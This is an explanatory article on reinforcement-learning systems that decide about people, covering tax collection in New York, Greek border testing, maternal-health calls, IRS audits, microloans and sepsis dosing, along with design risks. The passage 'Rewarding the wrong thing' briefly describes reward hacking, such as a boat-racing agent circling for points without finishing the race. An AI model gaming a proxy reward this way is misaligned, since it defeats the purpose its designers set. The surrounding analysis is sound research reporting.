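# Explaining and contesting decisions made by reward-trained automated systems

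## What is a reward-trained decision system?

A reward-trained decision system is one that learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns, largely by trial and error, which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the program's designer defines. Engineers have used the method for board games, robots and, more recently, language models, but an authority or a company can also apply it to people, for instance to decide which debtor gets a warning letter or which patient gets a stronger dose. The person affected may want to know why the system acted as it did, and to dispute the decision.

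Many of the best-known disputes over algorithms concern systems that are not known to be reward-trained. Some of those systems predict something about a person and leave the action to a fixed rule or an official. Explaining a prediction differs from explaining an action that a system selected for its later consequences.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is the system's record of a case at the moment it acts. For a tax debt, this might include the sum owed, how long it has been outstanding and how many letters have gone unanswered. An action is any move the system can make in that state. Each action brings a reward, which is a single number and may be negative, and takes the case into a new state, where the system acts again. The policy is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Two debtors with identical records are in the same state however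 much their lives differ, so the policy gives them the same action or the same probabilities. If one of them lost her job last week, that doesn't affect the policy's output until someone records it.

Rewards may arrive late, and the designer has to settle how much a late reward counts. The usual device is a discount factor, a number below 1, written γ (gamma). A reward one step away counts at γ times its size, a reward two steps away at γ squared, and so on. The action value then puts a figure on a choice. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, give the standard definition: the discounted total of rewards that one can expect from taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. That total splits into two pieces:

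Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. If the action closes the case, nothing comes next, so the second term is zero.

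### A worked case

Suppose a tax office can either send a debtor a letter or issue a warrant. The letter costs 10, collects 400 on average and closes the case. The warrant, a formal legal claim, costs 100 and collects nothing by itself, but it permits a levy (a seizure of wages or bank funds) one step later. A levy costs 200 and collects 1,500 on average. The designer has set the reward to the money collected minus the cost of collecting it, and the discount factor to 0.9. The figures are invented, but New York State's tax department has used a collection system built on the same idea.

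| Action | Reward now | Discounted value of the next step | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | 400 − 10 = 390 | none (the case closes) | 390 |
| Issue a warrant | 0 − 100 = −100 | 0.9 × (1,500 − 200) = 1,170 | 1,070 |

The warrant has the higher action value, so the system issues one, even though doing so loses 100 today. An officer who looked only at today's takings would call that a mistake.

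The result depends heavily on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with the debtor. At 0.3, the warrant is worth only 290 and the system chooses the letter; above about 0.38, it chooses the warrant. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, observe that laboratory researchers may adjust the time span over which a system plans until they get the behaviour they want. They warn that in real use, the harm to outsiders depends on that span. The system also relies on averages, so a debtor with an empty bank account still gets the warrant if her file resembles those of debtors who had money to seize, even though the levy will collect nothing. The distress of a seizure counts for zero here because the designer gave it no number.

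With so few states and actions, a user can see why the system prefers an action by looking at the learned values in the table, as Deproost and colleagues note. One could also split each value into the part that comes from collections and the part that comes from costs. Current algorithms mostly use neural networks instead, because they deal with far more states than a table can hold, so users have no table of values to read.

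### How the system learns

The example supplied the averages ready-made, whereas a real system has to learn them. Say that it starts with every action value at zero. It issues a warrant, pays 100 and, having no experience of levies yet, values the next step at zero, so its estimate for the warrant drops to −100. Then it tries a levy and records 1,300. Only when it next updates the warrant, from a new case or by going back over the stored one, does the 1,300 feed in and lift the estimate to 1,070. (Practical algorithms usually move an estimate only part of the way each time, so this takes many cases.)

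If the system had always taken the action with the highest current estimate and learned only from new cases, it would never have issued another warrant, and its estimate for warrants would have stayed at −100. Designers therefore build in exploration, which means the system sometimes chooses an action that looks worse than another, partly to learn its effect.

The simplest setting for exploration is the bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A bandit repeatedly picks from the same few actions and learns from their results. If the tax office has three wordings of its letter, a common method is to send the wording with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the three at random. About one debtor in fifteen then receives a wording that the system rates below its best. The system keeps a running average of each wording's results. If a wording has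 brought in 390 on average from 99 debtors and the hundredth yields 890, the estimate rises by a hundredth of the difference, to 395. More elaborate bandits take the state into account, so that large and small debts can get different wordings. But a bandit does not plan sequences of actions and considers only the immediate result. It would therefore settle on the letter, with an immediate result of 390, over the warrant, with −100.

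Because the system explores, the true reason for its decision about a person may be that it was trying something out.

An office will hesitate to issue warrants at random just to see what happens, but it can instead train the system on records of past cases. Each record contains the state, the action an officer took and the money that came in. However, the records show results only for the actions officers took. If officers never issued warrants against small shopkeepers, the records contain no evidence of what would have happened, and any value the system assigns to doing so is an extrapolation.

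Training can also continue after the system goes into use. Lambert and colleagues separate two kinds of feedback with the example of a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is cold, but its rule stays the same. A smart thermostat might also learn from its stored measurements to heat harder in winter, which changes the rule. In a reward-trained system that keeps learning this way, the current policy affects which data come in, and those data affect the next policy. Two debtors with identical files may then get different treatment in March and in September, and whoever reviews the March decision needs the March version of the policy. Lambert and colleagues add that the policy, the stored data and the surroundings become so entangled that the cause of a failure or success is difficult to trace. An operator can avoid some of these problems by freezing the policy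 between retrainings.

### How a credit score differs

A credit score only predicts an outcome. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes lending in two steps. A model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, based on features such as age, salary and use of existing credit. The lender then approves the loan if that probability is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, an applicant with an estimate of 0.82 gets the loan and one with 0.70 does not. Developers typically train such a model on past borrowers whose outcomes they know, and the lender decides how many mistaken approvals and refusals to risk when it sets the threshold. The model does not compare lending now with lending a little now and more next year.

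*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) explains why techniques for showing which features mattered to a prediction only partly carry over to reward-trained systems. They carry over because the model behind a score and the policy of a reward-trained system are often both neural networks that take in many features and output one answer. But the model and the features are enough to explain a prediction, while the causes of an action within a sequence may lie in the past or the future. For example, someone could list every entry in the debtor's file and still leave out the reason for the warrant, which is a levy that has not happened yet.

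In practice, reward-trained systems can be hard to tell apart from other decision systems. A credit score can be part of a reward-trained system's state, and a refusal looks the same to the applicant whichever kind of system produced it. Whether a system is reward-trained depends on how it was built, and often only the designer or operator can say.

### Explanation, recourse and contestation

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as the information a system provides about the cause of and reason for a decision. It distinguishes this from interpretation, the understanding a particular person gains from that information. If someone wants a different result next time, she needs recourse, which means changing her own circumstances so that the system decides differently. If she thinks the decision was wrong, she needs contestation, which means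 arguing that it was mistaken or unjustified and asking for a review or reversal.

The tax debtor could encounter all of these. The office explains that it issued the warrant because a levy should bring in 1,300 after costs. It might offer her recourse by telling her that her case will go back to letters if she pays a third of the debt by the end of the month. She would contest the warrant by replying that she paid in May and the office credited the payment to somebody else's account.

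In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where "revoked" can also mean reviewed, corrected or made again by rerunning the procedure. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it need not prove that the decision should be overturned. They also argue that people seeking recourse can cooperate with the operator because they accept the decision as sound and the advice as faithful to the system, whereas people contesting a decision suspect an error that the operator may have reasons to hide.

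Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes about herself. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid, and wants to change both that fact and the decision. If she contests the decision, she maintains that she would have repaid and wants the decision to reflect that.

A single explanation will often fail to serve both purposes. Much of the research deals with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Huang and Grote give the example of a loan that an applicant would have received with $5,000 more income, which is useful to someone who can earn more. They argue that the counterfactuals that are revealing for contesting a decision tend to concern features that should not have affected it and that a person cannot easily change, such as race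 or age.

Huang and Grote exclude from contestability the question of whether it is defensible to use the system for anybody at all. They call this justification, and they acknowledge that others define contestability broadly enough to include it. The narrower definition is easier to work with, but a debtor who objects to the whole practice of ranking people by expected revenue may feel that it leaves out her actual complaint.

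These distinctions come from work on predictive decisions such as loans, hiring and accusations of cheating in exams, and they don't fit the tax office perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues can call the refusal of a loan incorrect if the applicant would have repaid it, but no comparable fact about a debtor makes a warrant correct. The warrant depends on a forecast of reward, which may be wrong, and on the designer's choice of reward, which the debtor may disagree with.

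### The people involved

The designer chooses the reward, the discount factor and which information the state includes. The operator is the authority or company that uses the system to make decisions, here the tax office. It may have built the system or bought it from an outside firm. Front-line staff work for the operator and handle the cases. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

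Tomsett and colleagues divide the roles more finely. Their "operator" is whoever gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs, which in a tax office would be the front-line staff. In their loan example, the employee who meets the applicant runs the system and announces the result, but they count more senior employees as the people who decide, because those employees fixed the business logic. A debtor who phones the tax office may be in the same position as that applicant. The officer who answers can see a recommended warrant but perhaps not the 1,070 behind it, and had no say in the 0.9. The scheme also includes the people whose records trained the system (here, earlier debtors) and examiners, such as auditors, regulators and a defendant's lawyers on appeal.

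A good explanation depends on the role of the person receiving it. Designers want to improve the system's performance, and staff want to know whether they are giving it the right inputs. An affected person wants to know why the system made its decision, often to challenge or change it. This can conflict with other people's interests. For example, Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system well will game it.

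A decision is harder still to challenge when an official has the final say. Huang and Grote set such cases aside and assume full automation, because otherwise the affected person has to find out both how the system arrived at its recommendation and how the official used it. An official can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one.

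## Where have such systems made decisions about people?

People have received warrants from New York State's tax department, COVID-19 tests at the Greek border and phone calls from a maternal health charity in India because a learned policy selected them. Ride-hailing companies have also used reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers. In the studies described below on US federal tax audits, microloan collection and sepsis treatment, researchers only estimated from old records what a policy would have achieved.

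### New York's tax collection system

New York's Department of Taxation and Finance collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. Cases in its call centre used to follow one path: a phone call, then a warrant if the debt stayed unpaid, then a levy or a claim on wages. In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012), staff of the department and IBM call this inefficient and unfair, because a chronic non-payer and a person with a first lapse got the same treatment. The two organisations began discussing a replacement in 2005, and the resulting Case Identification and Selection System (CISS) went into operation in December 2009.

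The state consists of about 200 features of a debtor's file, including the total owed, the tax paid in the previous year, the number of payments since the department last acted, any bankruptcy filings and the number of "non-restricted" financial sources. A levy requires at least one such source. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) lists the actions, the staff time each takes and the most that the system may allocate in a day.

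| Action | Staff hours each | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contact by mail | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Contact by phone | 0.14 | 2,000 |
| Create a warrant | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Create an income execution (a claim on wages) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Create a levy | 0.09 | 5,000 |
| Visit in person | 0.625 | 5,000 |
| Move the case to a district office | 0 | 5,910 |
| Move it to the high-value team | 0 | 330 |
| Move it to collection vendors | 0 | 340 |
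| Move it to individual case enforcement | 0 | 100 |
| Take no action | 0 | 100,000 |

At these rates, a phone call to a debtor takes about eight minutes and a warrant, which is a legal claim against the debtor, takes 36 seconds. The call centre had 225 staff hours a day, enough for about 1,600 calls or 22,500 warrants if it did nothing else.

The reward is the money collected, although the design allows the department to add other measures of compliance. New York treated staff time as a limit on the whole allocation, rather than subtracting costs from the reward as the imaginary tax office did.

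Users in the department separately wrote about 300 legal and business rules, which a program applies to each file to mark every action as allowed or forbidden. The learned policy can choose only among the allowed actions. One rule forbids a levy unless the taxpayer has at least one perfected warrant (one that has taken legal effect). Another forbids sending a letter to an invalid address, and a third stops contact by mail while a promise to pay within 30 days is active. A debtor who got a letter while such a promise was active could point to the specific rule that was broken. If the system followed every rule, she could object only to how it ranked the allowed actions, which is harder to dispute.

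### How New York's system learned its policy

The developers trained the system on the department's own history. It held profiles of more than two million taxpayers, from which they typically drew a couple of hundred thousand, each recorded at five to ten points in time. A statistical program sorted these records into segments, groups within which a given action had a roughly uniform effect, and estimated that effect. A second program then decided how many people in each segment should get each action, so as to maximise

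Σ R(x, a) · M(x, a)

where R(x, a) is the estimated gain from taking action a on one debtor in segment x, M(x, a) is the number of debtors in that segment who get the action, and Σ means adding up over all segments and actions. The solution has to stay within the staff hours and daily limits, and each debtor gets exactly one action, which may be "no action".

The two programs repeat these steps many times, and a warrant gains value from the levy that may follow, as in the imaginary tax office. Abe and colleagues point out that this value also depends on whether the department will have staff to carry out the levy. So a debtor may get a warrant partly because of next month's staffing.

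The system doesn't store a simple forecast in dollars. Cases move at different speeds, so the developers used a quantity called the advantage, which compares an action with the best one available and divides the difference by the time until the next step:

A(s, a) = [ Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′) ] / Δt

In the imaginary tax office, the warrant was worth 1,070 and the letter 390. The warrant's advantage is zero, and the letter's is −680 if the next step is one time unit away, or −340 if it is two units away. New York's version replaces "the best action" with the action the system allocates under the limits. From these numbers, an official would learn how the options compared, but not how much money the department expected to receive.

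Abe and colleagues print several of the resulting segments. Segment 212 contains call-centre cases without a warrant in which the debtor paid little tax the year before, has made no payment since the last action and has at least one financial source that could be seized. The system allocated warrants to 5,103 of these cases and no action to 152. The developers took the condition about financial sources as a sign that the system was properly taking later actions into account, since a levy requires such a source.

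Segment 341 contains larger debts that appear collectible. The system sent 201 of its cases to a district office and left 1,424 alone. Abe and colleagues explain that it moved cases "within resource limits", so many of those 1,424 people were left alone for lack of capacity, a reason that appears nowhere in their files. The general form of the method turns such counts into probabilities, so about 12 per cent of the segment would go to a district office. The deployed version subdivides segments by the office holding the case, the district office it would go to and the actions the rules allow, so two people in the same segment may have different chances.

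### Staff and debtors in New York

Each week the system considers taxpayers whose files have changed or whose next review is due. Miller and colleagues report more than 30,000 automated collection actions a week and more than 8,000 tasks that need a person. Between 30 and 40 call-centre agents saw recommended actions on their screens, while hundreds of agents in specialised offices received only the cases the system sent them. A project team of 5 to 15 people checked the rules and allocations and oversaw the limits. Miller and colleagues do not report how often agents departed from recommendations, so one cannot tell how much difference human involvement made.

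They also don't describe any notice telling debtors that a learned policy had selected the action against them. The department could have reconstructed much of a decision on request, because each taxpayer's profile keeps a dated history from which staff can recover the state on any day. A full explanation would also need the model and limits used that week, and any later adjustment, since another module could change a recommendation to keep it consistent with those for related taxpayers.

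### What the developers reported

New York collected $83 million more in 2010 than in 2009, a rise of 8 per cent. Collections had normally grown by 2 to 4 per cent a year, so Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase. They expected it to add $120 million to $150 million over three years. Their paper gives the initial target as $90 million in one place and $99 million in another.

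The number of warrants fell by 9 per cent, while the money collected per warrant rose by 22 per cent. Levies fell by 3 per cent, and the money collected per levy rose by 11 per cent. The total collected therefore rose by about 11 per cent for warrants and 8 per cent for levies. The rise in the total is better evidence that the department was choosing its cases well than the rise per warrant, because any office can raise its average by dropping its least promising warrants.

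These are all the developers' own before-and-after figures. Miller and colleagues argue that 2010 should have been a weaker year. In 2009 a new programme had matched bank customers against lists of debtors and produced many accounts to levy, and the researchers did not expect as many again. The department also lost call-centre staff in 2010, and it had forecast growth of only 3 per cent. These arguments are sensible, but they come from the people who built and bought the system, and IBM was preparing to sell the technology elsewhere. Without a random group of debtors left on the old procedure, we can't separate the system's effect from that of the economy or the bank matching. The software could run two models against each other until one proved better, but Miller and colleagues report no such comparison with the old procedure.

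The 2010 paper instead uses past records to estimate how much the new policy would have collected. It weights each recorded result by how much more often the new policy would have taken that action than the officers did. If officers issued warrants in 20 per cent of some type of case and the new policy would issue them in 40 per cent, each recorded warrant counts double. By this measure, the learned policy clearly beat the department's past practice. However, the developers had to use the same records to estimate how officers had behaved, and an officer may have acted on something that was never recorded, such as what a debtor said on the phone. In that case, the method can attribute to the warrant a result that depended on what the officer knew.

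The claim that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced serious enforcement comes from a two-page paper with the same title, by Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011). It appears right after the percentages for warrants and levies, with no explanation of how anyone counted the taxpayers and no control group. In their longer account, Miller and colleagues say only that "thousands" of people avoided these measures. One person can receive several warrants and levies, so the fall in the number of actions isn't enough to work out how many people were affected. A decrease is plausible, but neither paper gives enough support for the figure of 35,000.

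### Is New York still using it?

The public evidence doesn't establish whether the learned system still runs. *Using Data in Audit Operations* (Carzo and Dence, 2019), written by the directors of two of the department's audit units, lists CISS as a tool for selecting audits using business rules and predictive models. The name was therefore still in use in 2019, but it covers more than debt collection. *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams, 2024) dates CISS to 2003 and describes it as a fraud-detection system.

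Williams also quotes Argi O'Leary, who ran civil enforcement at the department as a deputy commissioner and left in 2021. She said that the department used "automated business rules" for several purposes, including collecting overdue debts, and that she knew of no AI processes there. The department may have retired the learned policy, or she may have been describing it in operation, because the system outputs a set of rules that an ordinary rules engine can carry out. An official could see only those rules and not know that reinforcement learning produced them.

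Another former deputy commissioner, Bill Comiskey, told Williams that employees have the final say on whether to issue an assessment and that taxpayers can rebut it. His assurance is about whether a person owes the tax. The department uses the collection system only after an assessment has matured, when the remaining question is how to collect the money.

New York has begun to publish lists that might answer this question. NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) covers AI systems that directly affect the public, but it is incomplete. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that the State Police were missing, although state contract records show that they use an AI-powered threat monitor. A system's absence from the inventory is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't use it. State law imposes a broader duty. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure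 of automated decision-making tools by government agencies* requires each agency to list such tools on its website every year, with each tool's purpose and the date the agency began using it. The provision expires in July 2028.

### Border tests in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only a fraction of arriving travellers for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the bandit algorithm that selected travellers for testing between August and November 2020. Before arrival, travellers filled in a form with their country and region of origin, age group and sex. Eva used these details and recent test results from similar travellers to decide whom to test, within the testing capacity of each border point and laboratory. It was designed to find as many infected travellers as possible,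 but it also used some tests for exploration, in groups about which it had little information.

Bastani and colleagues, who built the system, estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. Border staff did the testing, and each traveller received a code that showed whether Eva had selected them, but not why. Greece stopped requiring the form in March 2022, which removed Eva's main input.

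### Calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and the charity has too few health workers to call them all. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested a system that picks which women to call each week, within the number of calls staff can make. The state is whether a woman is engaged, meaning she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week. The action is to call her or not, and the system earns reward for each engaged woman.

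This is a "restless" bandit, so called because a woman's state can change whether or not anyone calls her. Unlike a simple bandit, it ranks women by how much a call now should improve their later engagement. A woman ranks low if she will keep listening anyway or if a call is unlikely to bring her back.

The study followed about 23,000 women for seven weeks and compared this ranking with calling women in a fixed order and with making no extra calls. The group whose calls were chosen by the bandit had about 30 per cent fewer drops in engagement. The comparison groups make this stronger evidence than New York's annual totals, although listening to a message is only a proxy for a mother's health. Health workers hold the conversations, but a woman whom the system passes over keeps receiving automated messages and has no obvious way to notice that she was not chosen for a call. *Increasing Impact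 of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reported that ARMMAN was using a successor system continuously and had reached about 100,000 women with it.

### Choosing whom to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs operational audits, which look for unpaid tax in returns that seem suspicious. It also audits about 15,000 returns a year at random to estimate the total that taxpayers fail to report. The IRS uses these random audits to train a risk score that predicts which returns are likely to need a significant correction. The score is not known to be reward-trained.

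Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a bandit could choose tax returns to audit for the largest corrections while also estimating the average correction across everyone, including people it had not audited. The team included IRS employees and used the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population. The state was a set of 500 items from each return, the action was whether to audit it, and the reward was the tax correction the audit had produced. In each simulated year, the system chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

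These aims conflict because a system that audits only the returns with the highest predicted corrections collects little data on the others, so its estimate for the population relies on guesses. Henderson and colleagues propose adaptive bin sampling, which groups returns by predicted correction. The method favours the high groups but keeps a known chance of picking from each, then gives more weight to results from returns that were unlikely to be picked.

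Suppose the agency audits nine of 100 high-risk returns and one of 100 low-risk returns. The high-risk audits find $5,000 on average and the low-risk one finds $200. The plain average of the ten audits is $4,520, which is far too high for the population. With the weights, the nine audits together represent 100 returns and the single audit represents the other 100, which gives $2,600. This corrects the bias, but one audit now represents half the population. If that audit had found $2,000, the estimate would have been $3,500.

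The simulation showed the same pattern. In the table, "bias" is the average error of the population estimate and "spread" is how much the estimate varied between runs, both as percentages of the true value.

| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest prediction | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest prediction, with some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
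| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first three methods found amounts of tax that differed by less than the margin of error, so adaptive bin sampling removed almost all the bias with little loss of revenue. However, the spread of its estimates was about twice that of random audits. Henderson and colleagues regard biased estimates as unacceptable for many public purposes, but a single year's estimate with a spread of 31 per cent would also be of limited use to a government.

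The last column matters most to taxpayers. It shows audits that found less than $200, most of which put someone through an audit for nothing. With 600 audits a year, about 226 people would go through such an audit under adaptive bin sampling and 319 under random selection. Methods that were better at finding money tended to audit more people with high incomes.

Alan Plumley, of the IRS's research division, objected that the study ignores what audits cost. According to Shaw's *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds*, he thought that costs vary widely and that the agency should select audits by the ratio of revenue to cost. If one audit takes ten hours and recovers $10,000 while another takes a hundred hours and recovers $30,000, a system limited to 600 audits would select the second. For an office short of staff hours, the first is better because it recovers more than three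 times as much per hour. Plumley also thought that unbiased estimates for individual lines of the tax return mattered more than an unbiased estimate of the overall gap, and that doing more random audits might be cheaper.

Henderson agreed that cost was important but replied that an agency that puts its budget first might stop auditing parts of the income range where people do misreport. The objection still seems right as a criticism of the simulation, since New York had already shown how to include staff hours as a limit. Henderson's reply also raises the question of whether an agency should effectively exempt anyone from audits because checking them is expensive, and a better cost estimate won't answer that.

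According to the paper, the IRS was incorporating the study's results and those of related research into the "continual improvement" of audit selection. This doesn't establish that a bandit now selects anyone for audit, because the agency could have adopted only a better prediction model. The simulation didn't cause any audits, so there was nothing to tell taxpayers.

### Collecting microloans

Microloan companies often pursue late borrowers through a fixed sequence of harsh steps, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the debt. In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to work out from past loans whether such steps were necessary. They derived one strategy that treats each instalment separately and another that treats the loan as a whole. The first used harsh actions 49 per cent less often than the existing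 practice, and the second 60 per cent less often.

The strategy that optimises over each instalment generally avoids harsh actions. The strategy that optimises over the whole loan does very little early on, becomes more aggressive towards the end, and generally recovers more money. A borrower's chance of having her friends told about her debt thus depends on which strategy the designer chooses.

Yang and colleagues recommend the gentler strategies only for borrowers with good socio-economic backgrounds, and the choice between those strategies depends on whether the missed instalment comes early or late in the loan. For other borrowers, they found the original, intense approach more effective. A lender that followed this advice would keep its harshest methods for poorer customers because those methods worked on them. Friends and relatives who received the calls would have even less say, since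 they are not party to the loan. These findings are estimates from past data, and the study did not test the new strategies on any borrowers.

### Treating sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on hospital records to recommend doses of both. The system sorts patients into 750 states by measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Every four hours it picks one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid dose ranges with one of five vasopressor dose ranges. It is rewarded only at the end, with 100 points if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, so it has to learn from that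 one reward which of many earlier doses contributed to the result.

The researchers estimated that the learned policy would have done better than the doctors on average, and they found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. Factors missing from the records could bias this comparison, as they could New York's historical estimate. A doctor may depart from the usual dose because a patient looks sicker than her measurements suggest, and that patient is more likely to die whatever the dose.

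The AI Clinician is meant to advise doctors, who would still decide on the dose. The 2018 study did not use it to treat patients, and later experiments have tested how clinicians respond to its advice in simulated cases.

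## What goes wrong when decisions about people maximise a reward?

Any automated decision can be inaccurate or unfair. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that reinforcement learning adds a risk earlier, when a designer turns a task into states, actions and rewards. They group the dangers under four design choices. The last column of the table below applies each one to the imaginary tax office.

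| Design choice | How it can cause harm | In the tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon (how far ahead the system plans) | Other people bear costs that depend on the time span | A longer span favours the warrant over the letter |
| Defining rewards | The system satisfies the definition but not its purpose | It collects rent money and leaves the debtor homeless |
| Pruning information (what the state and actions leave out) | Risks move to people the system has no record of | The file doesn't mention the debtor's children |
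| Training multiple agents | Several systems adapt to one another in ways no designer chose | Two agencies' systems race to seize the same wages |

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) starts from the effects on society, discussing human oversight, safety, badly designed rewards, incentives to collect data, security and the automation of jobs. It agrees with Gilbert and colleagues about rewards but raises a different concern about information. Gilbert and colleagues worry about what a designer leaves out, while Whittlestone and colleagues worry about what companies will want to collect, since these systems need a lot of data and those that keep learning need a constant supply. The tax office could repair the omission in the third row by recording every debtor's family circumstances, but that would make the problem of data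 collection worse.

Both accounts are conceptual and take many of their examples from vehicles, energy and social media. The evidence for particular mechanisms comes from elsewhere and varies greatly in quality.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

A designer who can't measure a goal has to reward a proxy, and the system may earn that reward without achieving the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. Whittlestone and colleagues retell the case of a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded points, assuming that winning was the way to earn them. The system scored well by driving in circles and knocking over targets, and it never finished the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems, ten from the public record and 16 new. Such anecdotes show that reward hacking happens but not how often, and a boat race is very different from a decision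 about a person.

The best evidence about people comes from US tax audits, although nobody has shown that the system is reward-trained. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS has historically used a classifier to help select audits by predicting whether a taxpayer has misreported. Someone still has to choose which kind of misreporting the model should detect, and that choice has the same role as a reward.

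Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) cites an academic estimate that 78 per cent of the disparity comes from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers that can increase their refund. The IRS typically freezes a claimant's refund during an audit, which is serious for a family that depends on it.

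Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, which explains part of the gap, but the IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used audits of randomly chosen returns, which reveal errors whether or not a return looked suspicious. They simulated several ways of choosing 1.45 per cent of EITC claimants, the share that the IRS actually audited. "Perfect knowledge" means that the simulation ranked returns by their true errors, which no agency could do in practice.

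| How the auditor chooses among EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest underpayment of any kind, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

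The disparity reverses when the objective changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. A credit has a maximum, but the amount of business income a person can hide does not. When returns were chosen with perfect knowledge, 80 per cent of those chosen for overclaimed credits wrongly claimed a dependant, usually a child, while 86 per cent of those chosen for total underpayment hid business income. Errors about dependants were more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that one reason is a rule against claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if the claimant helps to support that child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

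The objective explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. A search for overclaimed credits with perfect knowledge would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, but the actual gap was 1.96 points. Elzayn and colleagues found that prediction errors probably add to it. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more likely to lack the father's details when a Black taxpayer claims the child, and changing the objective would not supply those details.

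One can defend the IRS's choice. Overclaimed credits lose public money, and the government had made these credits a priority for reducing improper payments. They are also cheap to check, since an audit of an EITC return costs the agency about $23 on average, compared with $370 if the return has substantial business income. However, audits chosen by the model that predicts total underpayment would find $10,164 each instead of $5,952, for about $310 more in examiners' time. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost. But each audit would cost roughly ten times as much, so without more examiners the IRS could do only about a tenth as many and, on these averages, would find less unpaid tax in total. Elzayn and colleagues also note that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put credits first. In the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness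 Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), a subcommittee of advisers reported that outside pressure over overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the algorithms.

So the disparity comes from a deployed system, but the evidence about its cause depends on simulations of a confidential selection process. The agency has since changed that process. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the division that handles most EITC audits started 53 per cent fewer of them in 2024 than in 2023. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two trials of machine learning, one of which looks for overstated business expenses. But it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity and had no results yet. The drop in EITC audits spares some claimants an audit, but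 it doesn't show whether the IRS chooses among them more fairly.

### Changing people to suit the reward

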